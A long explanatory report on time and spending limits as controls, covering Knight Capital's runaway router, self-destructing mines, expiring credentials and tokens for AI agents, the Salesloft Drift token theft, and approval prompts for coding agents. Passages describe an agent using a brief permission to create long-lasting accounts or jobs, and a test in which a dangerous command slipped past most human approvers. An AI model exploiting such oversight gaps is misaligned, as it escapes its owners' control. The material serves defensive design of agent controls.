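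Giving each payee a separate budget causes a similar problem, because adding a payee raises the total an agent can spend, as the payments company Dakota explains in its documentation. With budgets of $100 each, going from three payees to ten raises the total from $300 to $1,000 without changing any individual budget. Dakota therefore requires an overall cap, on either the amount or the number of payments in a set period, whenever someone adds a payee. Replacing a payee counts as adding one, because the new payee starts with an unspent budget.

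Measures against split and duplicate purchases also block some legitimate ones. A shop may charge separately for each delivery, and someone may want two identical presents. AP2's item list has to match a single checkout, so an agent can't use one list to buy shoes at one shop and socks at another. According to AP2, a future version could allow this if it had a way to prevent duplicate orders.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

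Stock trading firms faced this problem long before AI agents did. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its software kept filling orders it had already filled. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

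Knight's order router took customers' orders, split them into smaller ones where necessary, and sent them to the market. Power Peg, an old function in the router, used a counter to stop once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the router's code without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician forgot to copy this code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. When the market opened on 1 August, orders with that setting activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Power Peg no longer had its counter, so it kept sending orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded.

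The server received 212 small customer orders. In about 45 minutes it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for 397 million shares. The average trade was only about 100 shares, so a limit on trade size would probably have caught very little. Knight limited the price of each order, but that limit didn't apply to these 212 because they had arrived before the market opened.

Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account that received the unexplained trades, but it hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. By the end, Knight had unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in stocks it had bought and $3.15 billion in stocks it had sold short, together more than 3,000 times the limit. If the positions grew at an even rate, they passed $2 million in about a second.

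Knight relied on people to stop the router. Senior staff saw the account growing when the market opened, but their monitoring screen didn't show the limits or send alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but these weren't designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

### Who has to control the limits

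A US rule in force at the time, Rule 15c3-5 (Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011), already required brokers to have automatic financial limits. It covers all three kinds of cap in the worked example. A broker's controls must reject orders that would exceed a preset total for a customer or for the whole firm. They must also reject orders that are too large or badly priced, individually or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates.

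These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer with a fast trading program can't set its own trading limits. A broker may let another registered broker run some legal checks, such as those that depend on knowing the final customer. The first broker remains responsible for those checks and can't delegate the financial limits in this way.

The SEC adopted the rule in November 2010 and later found that Knight had been breaking it since July 2011 at the latest. The rule didn't prevent the loss because it only required brokers to build the controls, and no market system blocked orders from brokers that hadn't. The rule relied on each firm to review its own systems and on its chief executive to certify them every year. Knight's 2012 certificate did not state that its controls complied.

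Many of Knight's controls also checked orders too early, before the router received them, when there were only 212 ordinary orders. The SEC says Knight could have compared the orders leaving the router with those that went in. Knight knew how to build automatic limits, since one of its trading groups had some strategies that shut down when their losses got too large.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in October 2013, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was under 3 per cent of what Knight had already lost, so the loss was probably a stronger warning to other brokers.

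For an AI agent that shops, the wallet or card company is the nearest equivalent to the broker. It can count every payment made through it and refuse the next one, whatever the agent reports. But it can't see what the agent spends through a different wallet, so a user with two wallets needs either two smaller caps or a shared count.

Whoever controls the limit also has to set it at a sensible level. *Market Access Rule*, published by FINRA, which oversees American brokers, lists unreasonable thresholds among the problems FINRA's examiners were still finding in 2026. Some firms also let trading venues set the limits for them. Knight accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, so a firm-wide limit would have had to be large. A $10 billion limit would never have stopped the router. The $2 million limit on Knight's account for unexplained trades was low enough to work, but Knight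 hadn't connected it.

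## Mines that switch themselves off: legal limits and Gulf War results

Nobody can recall a sea mine that has drifted away, so an international agreement of 1907 required such mines to become harmless on their own. Hague Convention VIII, which the US State Department reprints in full, covers torpedoes and contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. It has three main rules:

- A drifting mine must become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of the person who laid it.
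- A moored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose.
- A torpedo must become harmless once it has missed.

Only the first rule sets a time limit. The other two depend on an event, which a mine could detect with, for example, a switch held in place by the pull of the mooring. A moored mine that stays on its chain can remain armed for years. Countries at war promised only to do their utmost to make these mines harmless "within a limited time", and to warn shipping when military needs allowed.

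### Why expiry was the remedy

The problem had become obvious in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. A Navy memorandum attached to the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the French Chargé d’Affaires* (1906) estimates that the two sides laid 3,000 to 5,000 moored mines around Port Arthur, in northern China. The mines' chains rusted or wore through. If a chain broke near the mine, the mine floated on the surface, where a lookout might see it in calm weather. If it broke near the seabed, the weight of the chain held the mine just under the water.

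Ships reported only 100 to 150 of these mines, so warnings covered a small fraction of them. The memorandum lists 19 ships that drifting mines destroyed off China in 1904–06. In September 1905 an American squadron passed a headland safely, and an hour later a steamer on the same course hit a mine and sank in ten minutes, killing 16 people. According to a cable in The Press' *The Peace Conference* (1907), China told the Hague conference that mines had killed hundreds of its fishermen and sailors.

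Making the owner pay for the damage wouldn't have solved this, because no one could establish whose mine had sunk a ship. The US secretary of state therefore wanted control over both where a mine was dangerous and for how long. For a drifting mine, a time limit controls both, since a two-knot current can carry it two nautical miles in an hour, 48 in a day and 1,440 in a month.

The US Navy wanted to ban drifting mines completely. It objected that people would disagree widely about what "a limited time" meant, and thought the limit should be no longer than a torpedo's run. The convention set a one-hour limit for drifting mines but kept the vague phrase for moored ones. Countries that didn't yet have suitable mines only had to convert theirs "as soon as possible", and the rules applied only if every country in a war had joined. Haines (2014), in *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, finds that the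 convention has not strictly applied in any war since.

### The 1996 rule for land mines

The modern rule for land mines has numbers in it. It comes from a protocol to the UN convention on conventional weapons, which countries adopted in May 1996 and which took effect in December 1998, according to UNODA's *CCW Amended Protocol II*. The technical annex of *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996) sets two limits for anti-personnel mines that artillery, rockets or aircraft scatter from a distance:

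- At most 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days.
- At most one in 1,000 activated mines may still work as a mine after 120 days.

The same limits apply to anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand, unless the mines are in a marked, fenced area that troops monitor. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need similar features only "to the extent feasible", with no numerical limit. Countries could also delay compliance by up to nine years for mines they already had.

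Self-destruction means that the mine blows itself up. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the US Congress's audit office, quotes an Army manual on how this works in American scatterable mines:

1. Signals at launch start the mine's timers, and a delay gives it time to land before it arms.
2. The mine tests its own circuits. About 0.5 per cent fail the test and explode immediately.
3. The mine stays armed until something sets it off or its time runs out. The usual settings are 4 hours, 48 hours and 15 days.
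4. It explodes when 80 to 100 per cent of the set time has passed, so a four-hour mine may go off after 3 hours and 12 minutes.

Self-deactivation is the backup if self-destruction fails. The mine needs electricity to fire, and its battery runs down irreversibly within 120 days. Self-destruction requires a timer, a circuit and a detonator to work after the mine has fallen from an aircraft or left a gun, but the battery runs down even if everything else is broken. A login credential with an expiry date is passive in much the same way. A battery that dies early prevents self-destruction, but it also leaves the mine unable to fire. The explosive remains, and somebody has to remove it.

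If self-destruction fails with probability *p* and the backup independently fails with probability *q*, a fraction *pq* of the mines will still work after 120 days. The limit requires *pq* ≤ 0.001, so if *p* is at the permitted maximum of 0.1, *q* can be at most 0.01.

It matters a lot whether the two mechanisms fail independently. Suppose the backup fails in only 1 per cent of all mines, but in 5 per cent of those that didn't self-destruct, because the same damage often disables both mechanisms. Then five in 1,000 mines still work after 120 days, which is five times the limit. A designer therefore has to test the backup on mines whose first mechanism has already failed.

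The protocol has no inspectors and specifies no test. It requires countries to design and build their mines to meet the limits, but this does not establish how the mines perform in a war.

### What a clearance company found in Kuwait

According to GAO, US forces used 117,634 of these mines in the 1991 Gulf War, five years before the protocol. That was the mines' largest combat use up to that time. Nearly all were Gators, a mix of anti-tank and anti-personnel mines that aircraft dropped in cluster bombs. The Defense Department put the self-destruct failure rate at 0.01 per cent, which implies about 12 duds.

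Conventional Munitions Systems (CMS), an American company that Kuwait hired to clear one of seven sectors of the battlefield, reported finding 1,977. That is about 165 times the expected number for the whole war, and 1.7 per cent of all the mines used.

CMS had more than 500 trained staff, including about 150 retired US military bomb disposal experts. Kuwait paid CMS for the area it cleared, so CMS had no obvious financial reason to inflate the count. A Defense Department project manager who visited in November 1992 thought its records were thorough and accurate.

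The department's 0.01 per cent came from proving-ground tests of almost 67,000 mines over 14 years, which left no live mines. With no failures in that many tests, the true rate under those conditions is very probably below one in 20,000. The sample was therefore large enough to support the department's figure, but the desert may have caused more failures than the proving ground. According to Army manuals, these mines are less reliable on sand, slopes, snow and hard surfaces. The same manual that describes the timers gives a self-destruct failure rate of 2 to 5 per cent, hundreds of times the department's figure.

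Some of the gap may come from counting mines that never armed. In Gator tests, about 3 per cent of the anti-tank mines and 5 per cent of the anti-personnel mines that survived landing never armed. At those rates, the war would have left about 4,000 unarmed Gators on the ground, twice the number CMS found in its sector. An unarmed mine is a dud, but its timer hasn't necessarily failed, and the protocol's limits cover only activated mines.

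Former CMS employees told GAO that the mines they had found had failed to self-destruct and might have exploded if disturbed. Some had experienced what they took to be Gators exploding with no apparent trigger more than a year after the war, when every battery should have been dead. They guessed that the desert heat was responsible. If they were right, a mine can still explode after its battery dies, even though it no longer works as designed.

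Time limits also depend on people knowing when and where the mines were laid. An Army review found that the Air Force had flown more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them, and that American ground units then moved through minefields they hadn't known about.

### The Defense Department's objections

The Department of Defense disputed a draft of GAO's report in a letter signed by Marshall Billingslea, a senior official. It made these objections:

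- The draft speculated that US mines might have caused some of 142 American casualties from unidentified mines or ordnance. The department said there was no evidence of this, and that unexploded ordnance could just as easily have caused some of the casualties attributed to mines.
- The CMS data were unreliable, with misidentified ordnance and confused names. CMS reported 746 duds of RAAM, an anti-tank mine fired by artillery, but US forces had fired only 432.
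- CMS also reported evidence that someone had used mines to attack an aircraft, which is not what mines are for.
- The draft confused mines with other unexploded ordnance by discussing failed cluster bomblets as a "de facto minefield". This made the mines' failure rate and the casualties from them look higher.
- The draft noted a lack of evidence that Gators had destroyed Scud missiles. Their purpose was to restrict the movement of the launch vehicles.
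- The draft had drifted from its original subject, the effectiveness of mixed anti-tank and anti-personnel systems, to a single war, so it wasn't an objective analysis of how useful mines are.

The department also said it had pointed out other factual errors in meetings, and it recommended several studies that it considered more rigorous.

GAO made some clarifications but stood by the report. It said it had already reported that records attributed no US casualties to US mines, and that the member of Congress who requested the work had agreed to its focus on the Gulf War. It added that the department had offered no alternative count, and that an earlier Army study had used the same CMS data to estimate the cost of clearing battlefields.

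The objection about RAAM is good, since CMS can't have found 746 RAAM mines if there were only 432. But even without any artillery-fired mines, the count includes 1,046 Gators, about 90 times the 12 or so expected at the department's rate. If CMS had also misidentified nine in ten of the Gators, the rest would still be about nine times the expected number.

Some of the department's experts suggested that US forces might have used many thousands more mines than they recorded, but that alone can't account for the gap. At a dud rate of 0.01 per cent, 1,977 duds would require almost 20 million mines, more than the American stockpile in 1990.

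The mix of mине types also casts doubt on the details of the count. Gator bombs held more than three anti-tank mines for every anti-personnel mine, but CMS reported 841 anti-personnel duds and only 205 anti-tank ones. Either the smaller mines failed much more often or CMS mislabelled some of what it found. The count is too uncertain to give a precise failure rate, but it is strong evidence that far more than one mine in 10,000 was left on the ground.

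The 1996 protocol would have allowed many more. Out of 117,634 mines, its 10 per cent limit would have allowed 11,763 failures after 30 days, and its second limit 117 working mines after 120 days. If each of the other six sectors had contained as many duds as CMS found in its own, the total would have been 13,839, or just under 12 per cent, but GAO had no information on the number of mines in those sectors.

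### Are mines with timers acceptable?

The negotiators of the 1996 protocol couldn't agree on a total ban, so supporters of a ban negotiated the separate Ottawa treaty, which prohibits all anti-personnel mines, with or without timers. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 122 countries signed it in December 1997.

The strongest reason for including mines with timers in a ban is that a timer doesn't restrict whom a mine can harm. Until the timer expires, an anti-personnel mine can kill or injure anyone who sets it off, whether a soldier or a child. A total ban is also easier to enforce, since an observer who finds a mine can't tell by looking at it whether the timer works.

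The United States, which never joined the treaty, argues that timers solve the main humanitarian problem with mines, which is that they kill people long after a war. The table gives a rough estimate of how much timers help, measured in "mine-days" (one working mine on the ground for one day), for a field of 1,000 mines that nobody triggers or clears. The last column assumes that 5 per cent of the timers fail, the top of the Army manual's range, and that those mines keep working until their batteries die on day 120.

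| Timer | Mine-days if every timer works | Extra mine-days if 5% fail |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 167 | 5,990 |
| 48 hours | 2,000 | 5,900 |
| 15 days | 15,000 | 5,250 |
| None, over 10 years | 3,650,000 | Not applicable |

Even with these failures, a 15-day timer reduces the exposure over ten years by a factor of about 180. But with a four-hour timer, about 97 per cent of the remaining exposure comes from mines that failed, so the failure rate matters far more than the timer setting. The table also leaves out the danger from explosives in mines with dead batteries.

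FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group in Washington, cites expert warnings that self-destruct mechanisms often fail and leave mines dangerous for decades. The Gulf War evidence gives more support to the claim of frequent failure than to the claim of decades of danger, because a mine with a flat battery shouldn't react to a footstep, although it may still injure someone who handles it. The Pentagon's claims, by contrast, have been very optimistic. In 2020 officials put the chance that an anti-personnel mine would remain active after its set period at six in a million, according to The Washington Times (2020).

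American policy has changed repeatedly. In 2022 the Biden administration banned the use of anti-personnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula, but in late 2024 it agreed to send some to Ukraine. On 2 December 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, cancelled the 2022 limits. The interim policy of the Department of War (2025), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, lets senior regional commanders authorise the use of mines anywhere in the world. It still forbids mines without timers, except for training in mine clearance. It also requires all mines, including anti-vehicle ones, to self-destruct within 30 days and have a backup in case that fails, a stricter rule than the 1996 protocol's.

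The policy states that such mines "do not pose a long-term hazard", provided they "reliably" self-destruct and deactivate, and it requires the military to keep testing its stockpile. Amnesty International USA objects that the change will put more civilians at risk and weaken the global prohibition on "indiscriminate weapons".

Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland began withdrawing from the Mine Ban Treaty in 2025, and the last withdrawal, Poland's, took effect on 20 February 2026. Ukraine says it has suspended the treaty for the duration of the war. The other members rejected this because the treaty has no provision for suspension and doesn't let a country withdraw during an armed conflict (Arms Control Today, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*).

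Finland plans to buy a million anti-personnel mines for €100 million, with production starting in 2028, according to *Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* (Zaghloul, 2026). Timers may be too tight a limit for a country defending a long border, because if it doesn't know when an attack will come, it would have to replace mines that expire after 30 days about 12 times a year. The 1996 protocol allows hand-laid mines without timers inside a fenced and monitored area, so a country that leaves the Ottawa treaty can use mines that never expire and still follow the protocol.

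Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). This total is weak evidence about timers because it includes casualties from mines with and without them, as well as from other explosives.

The American interim policy also encourages the military to buy devices that soldiers can switch on when a threat appears and off when it passes. This would let them deactivate a mine after laying it, which they couldn't do in 1907. But the switch-off signal may not arrive if an enemy jams it or destroys the unit that laid the mines, so these devices would still need a timer.

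## Credentials that expire: from login tickets to tokens for AI agents

People can end a program's access in the same two ways they can disarm a mine, with a switch-off signal or with a timer. Revocation works like the signal, because notice that the credential has been cancelled must reach every service that accepts it. With expiry, each service needs only a clock, and it rejects the credential once the expiry time written in it has passed.

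Revocation fails if the revocation message gets lost or if nobody knows the credential was stolen. Expiry works in both cases, but it also cuts off programs that have done nothing wrong, whether or not anyone is ready for it.

### Kerberos, leases and OAuth

Kerberos, a login system that MIT developed in the 1980s, gives users tickets that expire. A user types a password in the morning and gets a ticket, which the workstation exchanges during the day for tickets to the mail server, printers and other services. A ticket left on a shared machine is normally useless by the next day.

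Version 4 of Kerberos stored a ticket's lifetime as a number of five-minute units, up to 255, so no ticket could last longer than 21 hours and 15 minutes. That was too short for a simulation that ran for days. Version 5 added renewable tickets, which have two expiry times. A ticket stops working at the first unless the holder renews it, and no renewal can extend it past the second.

In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) used expiry to keep copies of files up to date. When a workstation copies a file from a server, it also gets a lease, a promise that nobody will change the file for, say, ten seconds without the workstation's approval. During that time, the workstation can use its copy without checking with the server. If someone else wants to change the file, the server asks every leaseholder for approval. If one of them has crashed or lost its connection, the server waits for the lease to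 run out and then makes the change.

The Andrew file system, by contrast, relied on messages. Its server notified workstations when a file had changed, and if a message didn't get through, the server made the change anyway. The workstation could then use an outdated copy for up to ten minutes, until its next routine check.

Gray and Cheriton also worked out how long a lease should be. If a workstation reads a file *R* times a second and the lease lasts *t* seconds, each request to the server covers about 1 + *Rt* reads. They measured *R* at 0.864, so a ten-second lease covers about 9.6 reads and cuts the checking traffic to roughly a tenth. A 30-second lease would cut it to about 4 per cent, but if a machine crashed, others would wait up to three times as long for its lease to expire.

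Leases need reasonably accurate clocks. A workstation whose clock runs slow may keep using a lease after it has expired on the server. A fast clock on the workstation is harmless, since it only causes extra requests.

OAuth, a widely used standard, lets one application use someone's account at another without knowing the password. The application often receives two tokens. It presents an access token with each request and, when that expires, exchanges a refresh token for a new one. In older documentation from the software company Salesforce, refresh tokens last by default until a user or administrator revokes them. A stolen access token stops working when it expires, but a thief who can use the refresh token can keep getting new ones.

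### Building a macaroon for an AI agent

A macaroon is a token that lets any holder add conditions but not remove them. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced the design in *Macaroons* (2014). A macaroon uses HMAC, a function that combines a secret key and a piece of text to produce a signature. Anyone with the key can recompute the signature, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the signature to the key.

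Suppose a company's accounts system stores invoices in folders and can pay them, and the company wants an AI agent to pay some of December's. The accounts system has a secret key *K*. It starts with a random identifier and adds four conditions, using each signature as the key for the next:

| Text added | New signature |
|---|---|
| Random identifier | *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier) |
| Action is "pay" | *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, action condition) |
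| Folder is "December invoices" | *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, folder condition) |
| Amount is at most $500 | *s*₃ = HMAC(*s*₂, amount condition) |
| Time is before 14:15 | *s*₄ = HMAC(*s*₃, time condition) |

The agent gets the identifier, the four conditions and *s*₄, but none of the earlier signatures. When the agent tries to pay an invoice, the accounts system recomputes the chain from *K* and checks that the result matches *s*₄. The system then tests the request against all four conditions, using its own clock for the last one.

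If the agent wants a sub-agent to pay the courier bills, it can add the condition "amount is at most $50", compute *s*₅ from *s*₄, and pass on the new token without contacting the accounts system. The sub-agent can't remove the condition, because that would require *s*₄, which it doesn't have. Adding "time is before 18:00" wouldn't give it more access either, since every condition must hold. When developers use macaroons with OAuth, the earliest expiry time applies (Madden, 2024).

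Anyone who keeps a broader copy of the token can still use it, so the company has to add its conditions before giving the token to the agent. The $500 limit applies to each payment separately, so the accounts system would still need to keep a running total, as a shopping agent's wallet does.

A macaroon can also require fresh proof from another service, such as one that keeps a list of cancelled tokens. This again requires a message, but if it doesn't arrive, the accounts system refuses the request instead of accepting a cancelled token.

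Madden gives the lack of a standard as a reason not to use macaroons. Silverlock's design for AI agents relies mainly on existing OAuth standards instead.

### How AI agents get short-lived credentials

AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends giving an agent a temporary credential, valid for 15 to 60 minutes, for each task. Each credential has its own policy, which can restrict the agent to certain hours or networks. If one operation needs greater permissions, the agent gets them for that operation only, and software removes them afterwards.

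Microsoft recommends putting time limits on permissions and tokens, and keeping an agent's identity the same from task to task. The logs then record all of the agent's actions under one name, and its owner has only one identity to disable in an emergency.

In Silverlock's design, the token is also tied to a second key, which the harness holds and the model never sees. Each request needs proof that the sender has this key, so a thief who gets only the token can't use it. Under the OAuth standard for this, the proof covers the request's web address and type but not its contents. The harness therefore has to make sure it sends exactly the request it checked.

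A task may outlast the agent's token, so the agent needs a way to renew the token. Before renewing it, Silverlock's system checks the task's original limits and which permissions the system has since removed. Renewal can't restore those permissions or extend the task's maximum lifetime, which works much like the second expiry time on a Kerberos ticket.

Delegation to sub-agents is harder. OAuth has a standard for exchanging one token for a narrower one, and the new token can record which agent is acting and which agents passed the job along. This exchange requires contact with the issuer, unlike adding a condition to a macaroon. Silverlock finds that existing tools handle a single handover better than a long chain. In the design, all the work for a task shares one set of limits, so if one sub-agent reads a confidential report, the others can lose their outside connections too.

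### A 15-minute token and a 24-hour token

The table compares two token lifetimes for an agent that works continuously and requests a new token halfway through the life of the old one. It covers the case where a thief steals one access token and can't renew it, and nobody revokes it.

| | 15-minute token | 24-hour token |
|---|---|---|
| Longest misuse after theft | 15 minutes | 24 hours |
| Renewals per day | 192 | 2 |
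| How long the agent can work if the issuer is unreachable | 7.5 to 15 minutes | 12 to 24 hours |

Short-lived tokens make agents more dependent on the issuer. If the issuer goes down for an hour, every agent with a 15-minute token stops for at least 45 minutes, while agents with 24-hour tokens keep working. The number of renewals is a smaller problem, since a thousand agents with 15-minute tokens would make 192,000 requests a day, or just over two a second.

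A company could reasonably issue 15-minute tokens to an agent that makes payments and 24-hour tokens to one that reads public documents. An agent that renews its 15-minute token every five minutes can always keep working for at least ten minutes if the issuer goes down, but it makes 288 renewal requests a day.

### When renewal never stops

If software automatically renews a token before it expires, the agent has permanent access. Gray and Cheriton noted in 1989 that a workstation that renews its leases early gets faster access to files, but keeps renewing them even when nobody is using the workstation. An agent that has finished its task could likewise keep renewing its token if its process is still running.

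Some refresh tokens have a rolling expiry, according to documentation from ServiceNow, a business software company. Each use extends the token's life, for example by another 30 days. An application that connects once a week therefore keeps its access indefinitely, and so does a thief who uses a stolen token that often.

Companies often give tokens long lifetimes to avoid annoying users. Microsoft once changed a default so that some refresh tokens had no maximum age, because repeated login prompts frustrated users and drove them to apps their employers hadn't approved. *Debugging Salesforce connectors*, a help page from the coding-tool company Replit, tells users whose connections expire to change the Salesforce setting so that refresh tokens stay valid until someone revokes them.

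Short lifetimes are still useful with automatic renewal, because they limit how long revocation takes. Somebody still has to notice that something is wrong, but the issuer can then refuse the next renewal without having to reach the agent or any of the services it uses. A 15-minute token will stop working within 15 minutes.

### Stolen tokens: the Salesloft Drift breach

In August 2025, thieves used stolen OAuth tokens to copy data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce accounts. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chat agent that the sales software firm Salesloft makes for company websites. Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025).

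Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* summarises an investigation by Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google. Between March and June, the intruder got into Salesloft's GitHub account and downloaded some of the company's code. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other software.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report for Google, in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, that the thefts from Salesforce ran from 8 August or earlier to at least 18 August. The thief searched the stolen data for passwords and access keys to other systems. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens.

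One of the victims, Cloudflare (2025), published a timeline of the theft. The thief first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August, explored it over the next two days, and came back on 16 August to count the support cases. On 17 August, the thief copied the text of the cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare found out about the theft on 23 August.

Google's and Cloudflare's accounts don't give the tokens' lifetimes, but the thief had working access to Cloudflare's data for more than four days. That is over 400 times the life of a 15-minute token with no renewal. Still, the copying would have fitted easily into 15 minutes, and a thief who knew time was short could have copied the data before exploring. The thief had also been inside Drift's systems, and might have been able to steal each new token as it arrived.

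Restricting the tokens by location might have helped more. Salesloft says all genuine Drift traffic should have come from a known list of internet addresses, and the thief used others. If Salesforce had accepted the tokens only from the listed addresses, it would have refused these requests, unless the thief had sent them through Drift's own machines.

Revocation was also incomplete and disruptive. Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected Drift with ordinary access keys had to cancel those themselves. As a precaution, Salesforce also disconnected Salesloft's main product, although it showed no sign of malicious activity. Records stopped syncing between the two systems, and customers had to reconcile them before reconnecting.

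### An expired certificate: the O2 outage

At 4:30 in the morning on 6 December 2018, a digital certificate expired and the British mobile network O2 lost its data services. A certificate is a signed file that lets one computer verify another's identity until a set date. This one was built into software that the Swedish company Ericsson supplied to track phones as they move around the network. Ofcom's *O2 network outage* (2019), a report by the British communications regulator, says the outage lasted almost 23 hours. It affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers, as well as customers of other companies that use its network.

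O2 assembled its incident team within 20 minutes, but finding a fix took around 12 hours. Engineers then had to restore data services gradually to avoid overloading the network, which also disrupted some calls and texts. Ericsson's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018) says that customers in several countries had the same problem, all with one of two versions of the software.

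Nobody had stolen anything, so the expiry stopped only legitimate use. Ofcom found that O2 hadn't broken its obligations, because Ericsson had never told O2 about the certificate and O2's tests weren't designed to find this kind of error. Ofcom now asks network operators how they track expiry dates.

### Web certificates that last 47 days

Despite outages like this, certificate lifetimes are getting shorter. CA/Browser Forum (2025), the industry group that sets the rules for certificates on public websites, voted to cut their maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47. Helme, in *Shorter certificates are coming*, gives the schedule:

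| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

One reason for short lifetimes is that revocation works badly on the web. Browsers have often accepted a certificate when they couldn't reach the service for checking whether it had been revoked.

A company with 1,000 certificates that each last 398 days has to replace about 920 a year. At 47 days, it will have to replace about 7,800. If its staff forget one in 500, the number of expired certificates will rise from about two a year to about 16, so in practice the company will have to automate renewal. Frequent, automated renewal should make a failure like O2's less likely, because a fault in the process shows up within weeks, while engineers still remember how it works.

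The Forum is also cutting how long an issuer can rely on an earlier check that the applicant controls the website's address, from 398 days to 10. Hicks (2026) points out in *47-Day TLS Certificates* that issuers will have to repeat the check for nearly every certificate. Someone who has lost control of an address therefore shouldn't be able to keep its certificate through automatic renewal. An equivalent check for an AI agent would confirm that its task is still running and that its owner still wants it done.

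### How a token's expiry differs from a mine's

A mine's timer is inside the mine, so if the timer breaks, the mine can stay live, as clearance workers reported after the Gulf War. A token's expiry time is a number that the service receiving the token checks, so the service refuses an expired token even if the agent has crashed or an attacker has taken it over. The agent can't change the number without invalidating the token's signature, and copies of the token expire when the original does.

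But a fault in the service affects many tokens, whereas a failed timer in a mine leaves only that mine live. If a programmer forgets to include the check, or the service's clock stops, the service may accept expired tokens from every agent.

Expiry can also stop many systems at once, as it did at O2. Engineers can stagger renewals, much as the timers in scatterable mines vary, so that a thousand agents don't all contact the issuer in the same second.

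An expired token is harmless, unlike an expired mine, which leaves explosive on the ground, but what someone did with the token before it expired may still cause harm. Cloudflare found 104 of its access tokens in the text that the Drift thief had copied, and had to replace them all. An agent could also use a ten-minute permission to create a new account or a scheduled job that lasts for years. AWS therefore recommends a fixed ceiling on an agent's permissions, which applies even if someone changes the agent's own policy.

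### Agents cut off halfway through a job

Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records from an old database to a new one, deleting each from the old one as it goes. Its token expires after it has moved 6,000 records. Neither database is now complete, and the agent no longer has permission to finish the job or undo it.

If an agent's changes are all within one database, engineers can group them into a transaction, which the database either completes or cancels as a whole. This doesn't work if the agent has also sent emails or paid bills through other services. Microsoft recommends practising "compensating actions", steps that reverse or make up for what an agent has done, such as closing hundreds of support tickets that it opened by mistake.

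Before starting a job it can't safely interrupt, the agent could also check how much time is left on its token. If the job usually takes six minutes and the token has four left, the agent should renew the token first or not start. Another option is a second credential that lasts longer but only allows the agent to undo its own changes.

Alternatively, the service could check the token only at the start of a job and let the job finish. Salesforce does something similar with refresh tokens. If one expires after an hour, a user in the middle of a two-hour session can carry on and has to log in again only when the session ends. Checking only at the start would keep the database move from being left half-finished, but a thief who started a large export just before the token expired could also finish copying the data.

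## Coding agents and approval prompts: what happens when limits are too tight

A system that requires a person to approve every risky action can interrupt an agent hundreds of times a day, whereas an expired token interrupts it once. Many people respond to the frequent prompts by approving them without reading or by turning the system off. Most of the evidence for this comes from coding agents, which write software and run commands on a programmer's computer.

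Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, at launch it could read files freely by default but needed approval to change a file, run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) or use the network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) adds that a few harmless commands, such as one that displays a file, ran without approval.

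A user who tires of the prompts can click "don't ask again", which adds a rule to an allowlist, so the list grows with use. A separate setting, bypass mode, turns off all prompts.

An allowlist can permit much more than its owner realises. Suppose a programmer wants Claude Code to run a project's tests without asking for approval, and allows every command that starts with "python". The agent can now also delete files, upload data or start any other program without asking, because a Python script can do all of these things.

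Rules like this are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule for shell commands by June 2026. Five per cent allowed any shell command, and another 43 per cent had rules like the Python one. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

### Do people read what they approve?

Anthropic's usage data showed that users approved about 93 per cent of prompts, and its newer figure, from August 2026, is 97 per cent. These rates don't establish that users are careless, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97 requests in 100 if 97 were harmless. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposed, but a plan gives them more to disagree with, such as the design of the program.

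Anthropic tested attention more directly in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. An automatic reviewer that Anthropic built to replace the user blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose by approving. They refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue. But fatigue during the session can't explain most of the failures, because testers approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early on. Some may already have been in the habit of approving prompts, or may not have understood the command.

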